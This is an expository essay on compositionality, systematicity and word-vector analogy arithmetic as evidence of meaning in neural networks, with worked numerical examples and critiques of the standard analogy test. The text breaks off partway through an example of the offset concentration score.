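# Analogy and compositional structure as evidence of meaning in neural networks

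## What compositional structure is supposed to show about meaning

A neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the outputs are right. A network that handles language encodes each word, name or sentence as a list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the network's representation of that word, name or sentence.

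Some word vectors behave as if they had meaningful parts. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "man" resembles the difference between those for "queen" and "woman", so people can solve word analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. Inside some language models, a single linear map takes the vectors for many countries to the vectors for their capitals. People disagree about whether such patterns give the parts of a representation meanings, as the words in a sentence have. The case that they do rests on an argument about language and thought that is decades older than today's models.

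### Words as vectors

The easiest way to make a vector for a word is to count its neighbours. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) take four snippets of text and count how often "a", "computer" and "pie" appear within four words of a target word. "Cherry" gets [1, 0, 1], "strawberry" [0, 0, 2], "digital" [0, 1, 0] and "information" [1, 1, 0]. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists put forward in the 1950s: words that occur in similar contexts, such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor", tend to have similar meanings.

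Modern systems learn their vectors in training, and a typical vector has hundreds of numbers or more. A word embedding is a single fixed vector for a word, so "mouse" has the same embedding whether it means the rodent or the computer device. A language model recomputes the vector at each layer using the surrounding words. The result is called a hidden state, and "mouse" gets a different one in a sentence about cheese than in a sentence about screens. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes the simplest case as a network with a lower half that turns a sentence into a vector and an upper half that turns that vector into an output.

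A vector of two numbers is a point on a flat map, and a vector of five hundred numbers is a point in a space of five hundred dimensions. Subtracting one point from another gives an arrow between them, and the way the arrow points, regardless of its length, is its direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces of a model's representations. In the simplest version, each concept has one direction, and moving a noun's vector along the direction for plurality, for example, makes the noun more plural. Researchers look for such directions with a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of the vector's numbers.

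To compare two vectors, one can multiply them number by number and add up the products. This sum, the dot product, grows with the length of the vectors, as Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out, so frequent words would look similar to everything. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing by both lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "digital" occurs near "computer" 1,670 times and near "data" 1,683 times; for "information" the counts are 3,325 and 3,982. On these two dimensions the vector for "information" is more than twice as long, yet the cosine is about 0.996. In the toy counts, "cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of 0.71, but "cherry" and "information" still reach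 0.5, entirely because both occur near the word "a". Cosine measures overlap in the data used to build the vectors, which may or may not reflect similarity of meaning.

### The meaning of "Anna sleeps"

Philosophers and linguists had a theory of how meanings combine long before anyone trained a network on text. Its core principle, compositionality, is that the meaning of a sentence or phrase depends only on what its parts mean and how they are put together (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004).

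Take "Anna sleeps", in a tiny world that holds only Anna, Ben and Carla, with Anna and Carla asleep. The name "Anna" denotes a person, Anna. The verb "sleeps" denotes a function, a rule that takes a person and returns a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false:

Anna → 1, Ben → 0, Carla → 1

Applying the function to the person gives the meaning of the sentence. Since sleeps(Anna) = 1, "Anna sleeps" is true. The same function gives 0 for "Ben sleeps", and working that out requires learning nothing new. Winter (2016), in *Elements of Formal Semantics*, treats "Tina smiled" in the same way and notes that a world of three individuals allows eight such functions, one for each way of sorting the three into smilers and non-smilers. Verbs with an object need one more step. In "Anna praised Ben", "praised" takes Ben and returns a function of the same kind as "sleeps", which then takes Anna.

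A truth value captures little of a sentence's meaning, since all true sentences have the same one. This treatment comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who therefore gave expressions a second kind of meaning, their sense, to distinguish the trivial "Cicero is identical to Cicero" from the informative "Caesar conquered Gaul". The first kind is enough here, because the function for "sleeps" is the same whichever name it is combined with, and people hope to find that constancy in a network.

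The case for compositionality is that it explains two facts about speakers. The first is productivity. People know finitely many words but can understand new sentences, with no obvious upper limit on how many. The second is systematicity. Anyone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake". It is less clear how far systematicity extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

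Neither fact strictly requires compositionality. In chess notation, "Nb5" records a knight's move to the square b5 but leaves out which knight moved and from where. A reader who has followed the game from the start can work this out in any game, including a new one, even though the symbols alone do not determine the move.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, starts from the claim that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who had learnt English from a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. This never happens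 with native speakers. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals are systematic too, so that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

Shared parts explain this regularity. If the thought that John loves the girl contains a symbol for John, one for loving and one for the girl, then a mind that can form it already has the parts it needs for the thought that the girl loves John. Each part must also make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. Idioms are an exception, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help with "kicked the bucket". Inference also depends on parts keeping their meaning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower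 than" means the same thing each time.

Fodor and Pylyshyn add that the parts must affect what the system does. A classical computer can have a rule that takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and writes "P", so the rule depends on the expression's structure. In the networks they had in mind, a unit labeled "A and B" excites a unit labeled "A". Only the label has parts, and removing the labels would not change how the network runs.

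*Systematicity redux* summarizes the resulting dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, but one that explains it by having symbols with constituent structure offers no alternative to the classical theory, because it only implements that theory, as a silicon chip implements a program.

Critics have attacked both halves of the argument. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky granted that symbol systems are automatically systematic and that networks have to be carefully designed to be so. He then tried to design such a network, using vectors that bind each element to its position by multiplication. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa denied that symbol systems are automatically systematic. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his example of a machine whose alphabet includes the words "John",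 "Mary" and "loves". Nothing about the alphabet stops its programmer from letting it write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, respond to this kind of objection by saying that symbol systems are systematic by default, since a system with gaps needs an extra rule to forbid some combinations. That seems right, but the explanation then depends entirely on the simplicity of the rules, and a defender of networks can answer that training also makes some solutions easier to reach than others.

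### From systematic behaviour to meaningful parts

If reusable parts with constant meanings best explain why people are systematic, then the same explanation seems to apply to a network that behaves systematically. Compositional behaviour has therefore looked like evidence of meaning. When a network correctly handles a new combination of words that appeared only separately in its training data, one might conclude that it has a part for each word and that the part means what the word means.

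Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) stress in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that Fodor and Pylyshyn were talking about representations, while most tests look at behaviour. They give an example from animal psychology, where researchers used a matching task to find out whether animals grasp the relation "same". Further experiments showed that some animals solved it by responding to how much variety a set of items contained. Goodale and Mascarenhas have a starker example, a language with just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list of the four covers every combination but has no parts corresponding to a, b or R. Nobody can list all of English, so success on a large scale does count against mere memorization, but a model could still be using one of many mechanisms between a list and a system of symbols.

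Large language models handle new sentences well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if they do so without composing meanings, they are counterexamples to the claim that such competence requires composition. Systematic behaviour in a network is therefore evidence either that it has meaningful parts or that Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was not the only possible one, and more behaviour of the same kind will not settle which. This ambiguity explains some of the current disagreement. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that the gap in compositional behaviour between networks and people is smaller than ever. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even closing the gap would not answer the challenge, because they want an explanation of why there are no minds that can form only some of the combinations.

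### What would count as a word-like meaning

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for representations with parts that are stable, reusable and about something. A stable part contributes the same thing in every context, and a reusable part occurs in many different wholes. A part with all three properties has a word-like meaning, even if it isn't a word. On road signs, for example, a red ring with a diagonal bar means that whatever is pictured inside it, such as a truck or a left turn, is forbidden.

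A representation can have some of these marks without the others. The letter "t" is stable and appears in thousands of words but is about nothing, while a fire alarm is about fire but doesn't combine with other signals into a larger message. Stability is the most disputed mark. Smolensky expected a network's representation of coffee to vary with its context, so that subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee" would leave something different from what the same subtraction leaves for a man or a tree. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought inference could not work with such variation, but they allowed for a milder kind. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, yet "good" may mean the same thing in both, that something answers to our interest in things of its kind. If so, stability requires that the rule for a word's contribution stay the same, even if the result varies,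 and a change in a hidden state across contexts does not by itself show that the word's contribution has changed.

### Structure, use and meaning

Whether a network has compositional structure, whether it uses that structure, and whether the structure gives the parts a meaning are three separate questions. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another, and an invented case shows why they should not.

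Imagine a network that only counts the words in a message. Each word has a fixed vector of 101 numbers, of which the first hundred are random and the last is always 1. The network adds up the vectors of the words and outputs the last number of the sum. Subtracting the vector for "Ben sleeps" from the vector for "Anna sleeps" leaves the vector for "Anna" minus the vector for "Ben", and so does subtracting "Ben sings" from "Anna sings". The vectors for the four sentences therefore have compositional structure: they form a parallelogram, and a probe could easily learn to tell which person a message mentions.

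The network does not use the hundred random numbers in each message, since every count stays correct when they are all set to zero. The vector for "Anna" does not mean Anna either. It was picked at random, and swapping it with Ben's would change no output. The network cannot even mistake Anna for Ben, because nothing it does depends on which of them a message names.

Real networks contain such unused encodings. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on artificial tasks and found that they encoded linguistic properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the data. To test whether a network uses a property, researchers have to delete or alter something in the vector and see how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct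 and a probe that reads from its hidden states whether a statement is true. They broke the hidden states down into thousands of features. Deleting features that affected both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The study covers only one model and one task, but it shows that features a probe relies on can have little effect on the model's answers.

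Showing that a network uses a vector does not settle what the vector means. Suppose the word counter also learns to print "Hello, Anna" whenever Anna's vector is in the sum. The vector could be about the woman, the four-letter name or only the greeting that follows, and theories of what fixes content give different answers. Harding, like many philosophers, also requires that a representation be able to be wrong. If a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb, something inside it has misrepresented a noun. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models work partly by using representations. For Yetman, the system must be able to exploit the information in a representation, exploiting it must contribute to robust behaviour, and the representation must play a causal part in that behaviour.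 A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman stays neutral on whether the models represent the world or only features of text.

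## Solving analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors

The best-known evidence that word vectors have meaningful parts is that adding and subtracting them solves analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The idea of solving analogies this way began in psychology, as a theory of how people reason.

### Analogies as parallelograms

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, started from a map of 30 mammals. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different the animals in each pair were, and a scaling program had converted the ratings into points in three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness, with similar animals close together. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that analogies depend on direction as well as distance. Rat is to pig as goat is to cow if the step from rat to pig has about the same length and direction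 as the step from goat to cow. Each step is an offset, the difference between two vectors. When the two offsets are equal, the four points form a parallelogram.

To complete an analogy, one adds the offset from the first animal to the second to the position of the third. This gives an ideal point, and the model predicts that people will prefer the answer closest to it. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems. Their first choice was the animal nearest the ideal point 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The choices fitted a formula in which the chance of picking an animal at distance d from the ideal point is proportional to e^(−αd), with the same constant α for all the problems.

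Rumelhart and Abrahamson also taught 25 students three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, using only analogies. On the map, the bof lay between the elephant and the camel. After at most five practice problems, the students solved analogies about the new animals as well as other students had solved analogies about real ones. When they rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones, their ratings correlated with the distances on the map at 0.90 or more. Several described the bof as camel-sized. The students had learned usable concepts through relations to other concepts, but only within a small map built from other people's judgments.

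### The rule, with numbers

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig tried the parallelogram on word vectors learned from text by a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time. They wrote 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported 35% accuracy on these questions for vectors of this kind. This is far above chance, since the answer could be any word in a vocabulary of 82,000.

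Write the question as a : a\* :: b : ?, so that a is "man", a\* is "woman" and b is "king". The rule returns the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, a\* − a + b)

where x can be any word in the vocabulary except a, a\* and b, one of which often lies closest to the computed point.

Suppose that man is (1, 0), woman is (1, 1), king is (3, 0.2) and queen is (3, 1.1). One can think of the first number as rank and the second as femininity, though the dimensions of real word vectors are rarely so easy to read. The offset from man to woman is

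(1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1)

and adding it to king gives (3, 1.2). No word has exactly this vector. The cosine between (3, 1.2) and queen is

(3 × 3 + 1.2 × 1.1) / (3.231 × 3.195) ≈ 0.9996

If we add prince at (2, 0.1) as a competing answer, its cosine with the target is 0.946, which is lower than queen's, so queen is the answer. The four words don't form a perfect parallelogram, because the offset from king to queen is (0, 0.9) rather than (0, 1). The rule still gives the right answer as long as no other word is closer to the target.

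### The standard test

Mikolov, Chen and colleagues introduced two faster ways of learning word vectors, which became known as word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, adjusts each word's vector to help predict nearby words. The training does not involve analogies. To test the vectors, they built a set of 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories, which became the standard test. About 8,900 questions are "semantic" and the rest are "syntactic", mostly testing inflection, as in "walking" and "walked". An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the expected word, so synonyms count as wrong.

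With all models trained on the same text, the recurrent network's vectors scored 9% on this test's semantic questions and skip-gram's scored 55%. Mikolov and colleagues reported that the best skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 dimensions and were trained on six billion words, scored 65.6% overall.

An overall accuracy score hides large differences between categories of analogy. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and reported their accuracy by category. The table shows some of their results, with the number of questions in each category as listed by Linzen (2016) in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. The accuracies are for a multiplicative version of the rule, explained below, which does slightly better than the original.

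| Category | Example | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens : Greece | 506 | 91% |
| Nationalities | Albania : Albanian | 1,599 | 89% |
| Comparatives | bad : worse | 1,332 | 86% |
| All capitals | Abuja : Nigeria | 4,524 | 78% |
| Plural nouns | banana : bananas | 1,332 | 72% |
| US cities | Chicago : Illinois | 2,467 | 57% |
| Adjectives to adverbs | amazing : amazingly | 992 | 24% |
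| Currencies | Algeria : dinar | 866 | 15% |

Facts and inflection each include both easy and hard categories, so the division between them does not explain the differences. The semantic part also samples meaning narrowly. The two capitals categories and the US cities supply 7,497 of its 8,869 questions (85%), and the rest cover only currencies and gender.

The test also has far fewer word pairs than questions. Its makers listed pairs by hand and then combined them, so 23 pairs yield 23 × 22 = 506 questions. *SubGram* (2018), a paper on building word vectors from parts of words, counts only 313 distinct pairs behind the 10,675 syntactic questions. A single badly placed word vector can therefore make dozens of answers wrong.

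A relation that holds in both directions, such as "opposite of", cannot be a single nonzero offset. If it were a fixed offset r, going from "old" to "young" would add r, and going back would add r again. The two steps must cancel, so r would be zero. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, asked people how similar the relations in two word pairs were and compared the ratings with the cosine between the pairs' offsets. The ratings and cosines matched best for relations like that between farmer and tractor, and did not match at all for synonyms and contrasts.

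### The same rule without the parallelogram

Levy and Goldberg showed that the rule has another description. Scale every word vector to length 1, as Mikolov and colleagues did in their experiments. The cosine between a candidate x and the computed point is then

x · (a\* − a + b) / |a\* − a + b|

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change which one wins. Multiplying out the numerator gives x · a\* − x · a + x · b, and for vectors of length 1 each dot product is a cosine. The rule therefore picks the word with the highest value of

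cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

It searches for a word similar to "woman" and "king" but unlike "man". After scaling, "queen" scores 0.907 − 0.939 + 0.960 = 0.93 in the example above, and "prince" scores 0.74.

This makes one kind of mistake easy to understand. Asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the rule answers "Mosul", a large Iraqi city, when the right answer is "Iraq". In vectors that Levy and Goldberg built directly from word counts, the scores were:

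- Mosul: 0.031 (England) − 0.031 (London) + 0.244 (Baghdad) = 0.244
- Iraq: 0.049 (England) − 0.038 (London) + 0.206 (Baghdad) = 0.217

Iraq is over one and a half times as similar to England as Mosul is, which is the clue that the answer should be a country. But both similarities are tiny, and the larger similarity to Baghdad decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying instead:

cos(x, a\*) × cos(x, b) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

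The small constant prevents division by zero, and the method first rescales cosines that could be negative to the range from 0 to 1. Multiplication depends on ratios, so increasing a small similarity by half has the same effect as increasing a large one by half. Iraq now scores higher than Mosul, 0.259 to 0.236. On the standard test, the change raised the accuracy of the skip-gram vectors from 62.7% to 66.7% and that of the count vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%. The gain for learned vectors is modest, and Linzen found an average gain of only three points.

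The additive rule and the sum of three cosines are the same calculation, so none of this refutes the parallelogram, but it does weaken the inference from a right answer to parallel offsets. "Queen" may rank first mainly because it resembles "king", with "woman" and "man" adding just enough to the score to place it above other royal words. The multiplicative rule also works at least as well on this test, without adding an offset or arriving at any point in the space.

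The mistakes also suggest that the rule's answers depend largely on similarity to b. On verb questions, Levy and Goldberg found that answers with the right verb in the wrong form were over ten times as common as answers with the right form of the wrong verb, so the rule stayed close to b much more reliably than it applied the relation.

Another method looks for parallel offsets directly, choosing the x for which x − b points most nearly in the same direction as a\* − a. With skip-gram vectors, this cut accuracy on the standard test from 62.7% to 14.5%. The method ignores distance, so in the example with king and queen, any word straight above king would tie with queen, however far up it was. It finds feminine words unrelated to royalty. The poor score therefore does not show that the true offsets point in unrelated directions. On a different test, which involved ranking word pairs already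 chosen as plausible, the method scored 45%, compared with 38% for the standard rule.

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules on a broader test with forty relations. One rule, LRCos, trains a classifier to recognize the right kind of word, such as a capital city, and combines the classifier's output with similarity to b. LRCos uses no offset, yet it answered 46% of the questions with word2vec vectors, against 32% for the standard rule, so an offset is at best one of several ways to find the answer. With OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, the standard rule did better, answering 41% against 38% for LRCos.

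### Why transfer looks like meaning

The best argument for reading offsets as meaningful is that they transfer. The offset from man to woman comes from two words, and neither of them is "king" or "queen". If it leads from king to queen, from brother to sister and from grandson to granddaughter, then these pairs seem to differ in the same component. Suppose that each vector is a sum of parts:

king = royal + male, queen = royal + female
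man = person + male, woman = person + female

If king = royal + male and woman − man = female − male, then woman − man + king = (female − male) + (royal + male) = royal + female, which is queen. The rule works because "male" is the same vector in "king" and "man", so it cancels. This meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that a symbol make the same contribution wherever it occurs.

Results from averaging support the view that each pair's offset combines a shared part with something peculiar to the two words, since the peculiar parts should tend to cancel over many pairs. Mikolov and colleagues gained about ten points by using the average offset of ten example pairs instead of the offset of one. In Mahajan and colleagues' comparison, averaging beat the standard rule for all 13 models. However, averaging would also help if the average offset only led from the region of countries to the region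 of capitals, without picking out the right capital.

Word vectors can still solve an analogy after researchers remove every co-occurrence of the word pairs in its relation, such as king and queen, from the training text. The offset between the two vectors must then come from the other words that each word appears with, rather than from a memorized link between the pair. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski and Bahri, 2025) seeks to explain this earlier finding.

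People's judgments give the parallelogram some independent support. Peterson and colleagues found that when people complete analogies themselves, a rule that ranks words by their similarity to b predicts the full range of answers better than the parallelogram does. That might only be because good answers are hard to think of. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, had six language models complete the same problems and asked people to rate both sets of answers. The models' answers outscored the human ones by a wider margin where their offsets were more nearly parallel in GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from co-occurrence counts. Where the models' answers were more similar to b, the margin was slightly smaller. Parallel offsets thus track something that people recognize as sameness of relation, beyond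 similarity between the words.

The result is less informative about the language models that wrote the answers. Parallel offsets in the internal vectors of four of these models predicted the ratings much more weakly than offsets in GloVe did, with standardized coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. Mahajan and colleagues fed single words to Meta's LLaMA3-8B and found that the standard rule, applied to its final hidden states, solved only 5% of their analogies, although a word without a sentence is an unusual input for such a model. A model can evidently complete analogies well without solving them by this arithmetic on its own vectors. Even in word2vec, the researcher does the subtracting and adding. Skip-gram only predicts neighboring words, so its success on the test doesn't show whether the network itself ever uses an offset.

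To encode "capital of", the offset must also lead from France to Paris and not to some other capital. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) checked this by comparing the offsets of correctly matched pairs with those of shuffled pairs, such as France and Ottawa. The correct pairs had more nearly parallel offsets in several standard sets of word embeddings, so at least some of the structure is real, though Fournier and colleagues conclude that the usual test measures it poorly.

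## Why correct analogy answers can be artefacts of the test

The analogy rule can find the right word even when the offsets it relies on point in quite different directions. The example below uses two-dimensional vectors, and b\* is the right answer to the question a : a\* :: b : ?

a = (1, 0), a\* = (0.95, 0.10)
b = (0, 1), b\* = (0.1, 1)

The offset from a to a\* is (−0.05, 0.10), and the offset from b to b\* is (0.1, 0). Their cosine is about −0.45, so the four words are nowhere near forming a parallelogram. Adding the first offset to b gives the point (−0.05, 1.10), which has these cosines with the four words:

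- b: 0.999
- b\*: 0.989
- a\*: 0.06
- a: −0.05

The closest word is b, but the rule never returns a, a\* or b. It returns b\*, which is the next closest because it lies near b, and the answer counts as correct. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, the opposite of what the analogy requires, gives (0.05, 0.90) and also leads to b\*.

### Solving the questions without the relation

Linzen measured how much of the rule's success on the standard test could arise this way, using skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and other web text. When the rule could return any word, it returned b in 93% of cases and a\* in 5%, so at most 2% of its answers were right. Excluding the question's words is sensible when the aim is to solve analogies, since a person would not repeat them either, but it is a problem when studying how the vectors are arranged. The exclusion remains normal practice, and Mahajan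 and colleagues applied it in their 2025 comparison of embeddings.

Linzen then tried three rules that ignore or reverse the relation in the example pair. The first ignores the pair and returns the nearest neighbor of b. The second looks for a word similar to both a\* and b but ignores a. The third subtracts the offset from b instead of adding it. On plurals, returning the nearest neighbor of b was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset was right 45% of the time. A plural noun usually lies close to its singular, so high accuracy on plurals is weak evidence that "dogs" minus "dog" is parallel to "bananas" minus "banana".

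The full rule beat all three alternatives in every category, so the offset adds something, but it is hard to tell how much from accuracy alone. Linzen compared three sets of vectors that differed in how many surrounding words counted as context during training. The vectors trained with two words on each side had the lowest score, 53%, but gave the most evidence of consistent offsets, because the rule beat choosing the nearest neighbor of b by 42 points. With ten words on each side, the rule scored 58% but beat that alternative by only 33 points.

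Linzen also turned the questions around. "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to what?" becomes "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" If offsets were all that mattered, this should make no difference. In the original direction, the computed point misses the right answer by

(b + a\* − a) − b\* = (a\* − a) − (b\* − b)

and in the reversed direction it misses by

(b\* + a − a\*) − b = (b\* − b) − (a\* − a)

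These two errors have the same length and point in opposite directions. Yet reversing the city-to-state questions cut accuracy from 69% to 17%. Some of this drop occurs because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% on common capitals, where countries and capitals match one to one. Reversing a question changes how crowded the space around the answer is. Across the 14 categories, the change in the rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in accuracy for simply returning the nearest neighbor.

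### Dependence on similarity

The standard test has few kinds of relation, and many of them are easy. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations and yields about 98,000 questions. They sorted the questions by the cosine between b and the correct answer. The table shows some of their results for GloVe vectors and includes, for comparison, LRCos, which uses a trained classifier instead of an offset.

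| Cosine between b and the answer | Share of questions | Offset rule | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% | 47.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

We should expect some dependence on similarity. If "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, they should be alike in everything else. But if every pair in a relation had exactly the same offset, the rule would give exactly the right answer, however far that answer was from b. The steep fall in accuracy suggests that offsets vary from pair to pair, and that the rule can still find the answer despite this variation when the answer is close to b.

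Rogers and colleagues show the variation by asking which word relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire". The answer should be "remarry", but the rule returns "fiancée". They asked the same question with ten different example pairs, and only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Tell" and "retell" led to "betrothed", and "appear" and "reappear" led to "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same every time, so it cannot explain why one pair works and nine fail. The offsets for "re-" must differ between pairs, even though the prefix has a fairly regular meaning.

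Excluding the input words can also rule out the right answer. Snow is to white as sugar is to white, but the offset rule cannot return "white" because it is an input word. The rule's accuracy on GloVe vectors falls to 10% on questions where a\* and the right answer have a cosine above 0.9. In many of these questions, the right answer is one of the input words.

### How the exclusion produced "biased" analogies

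*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the usual programs for solving word analogies cannot return a word that is in the question. If the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", they cannot return "doctor". Many people have taken the famous answer, "nurse", as evidence that word vectors absorb sexist stereotypes from text, along with another famous analogy, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

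They reran the examples with the exclusion and without it, on vectors that Google had trained on news text:

| Question | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The right-hand column does not show that the vectors are free of bias, because the rule tends to return an input word when the inputs are allowed. For example, it tends to complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", which does not show that "king" is gender-neutral. Allowing the inputs cut accuracy on the standard test as a whole from 74% to 21%. The answer "doctor" is therefore nearly as uninformative about bias as the answer "nurse" is when "doctor" is excluded. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases, and cite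 other methods that detect them more reliably.

The formula and the number of words searched also affect the answers. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose 2016 paper made the homemaker example famous, used a different formula and searched only the 50,000 most frequent words. With those settings, man is to doctor as woman is to midwife. The limit excluded "gynecologist", which is number 51,839 in the list and becomes the answer when the vocabulary is 100,000 words. That answer may reflect who the patients are rather than who the doctors are, just as the same vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" with "veterinarian".

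Researchers who expect a biased answer can also find one by looking further down the list of candidate answers. Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported in 2019 that black is to criminal as caucasian is to police. They had accidentally run the question in reverse, and had actually found that caucasian is to criminal as black is to police. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the new examples, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

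### Why failing without the exclusion proves little

In a recent replication, *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Contessi, Fosci and Psaila generated new word pairs, mostly from a lexical database, and compared the parallelogram rule's accuracy with and without excluding the input words as answers. Allowing the input words reduced accuracy from 79% to 29% on capitals, from 81% to 11% on comparatives and from 68% to 5% on plural nouns. They argue that offsets cannot represent relations at all. One of their reasons is mistaken. They claim that "trains" minus "train" and "dogs" minus "dog" must point in different directions because trains and dogs lie in different regions of the space, but two arrows can be parallel wherever they start.

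The drop in accuracy is better evidence, but it shows only that the offsets are not parallel enough to pass a demanding test. Fournier and colleagues worked out how demanding it is. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1, and write o₁ for the offset a\* − a and o₂ for the offset b\* − b. The rule computes the point b + o₁. This point is closer to b\* than to b if

(b + o₁) · b\* > (b + o₁) · b

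Subtracting the right side from the left gives (b + o₁) · o₂ > 0. Since b · o₂ equals cos(b, b\*) − 1, the condition becomes

o₁ · o₂ > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

The right side is half the squared length of o₂, so if the two offsets are equally long, the condition reduces to cos(o₁, o₂) > 0.5, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. In a space of 300 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Offsets 65 degrees apart would be much closer to parallel than expected by chance, but the rule would still return b every time.

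Fournier and colleagues also found that real offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one to b moves the point a long way, but into a part of the space with no words in it, so b is still the nearest word. This differs from the example at the start of this section, where the point stays close to b because the offset is tiny, and from the similar explanation that Rogers and colleagues offer for real vectors.

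### Testing the offsets themselves

The standard test is too lenient and the version without the exclusion is too strict, so Fournier and colleagues looked for a way to measure parallel offsets without searching for a nearest word. They began by splitting up the score that the rule gives to the right answer. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

(b + o₁) · b\* = b · b\* + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · b

The first term is the similarity between b and the answer. The second grows as the two offsets become more parallel, and the third is the same for every candidate. In the example with four made-up words, the terms are 1, −0.005 and 0.10, so the second term does not help produce the right answer. In Google's word2vec vectors, the second term was usually positive but almost always smaller than the first.

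The obvious remedy is to compute the second term alone. For each relation, one takes the offset of every word pair, scales it to length 1 and averages the cosines between all the offsets. Fournier and colleagues call this average the offset concentration score. It has a flaw of its own. Suppose that countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another:

France = (0, 0), China = (0, 1)
Paris = (10, 0), Beijing = (10, 1)

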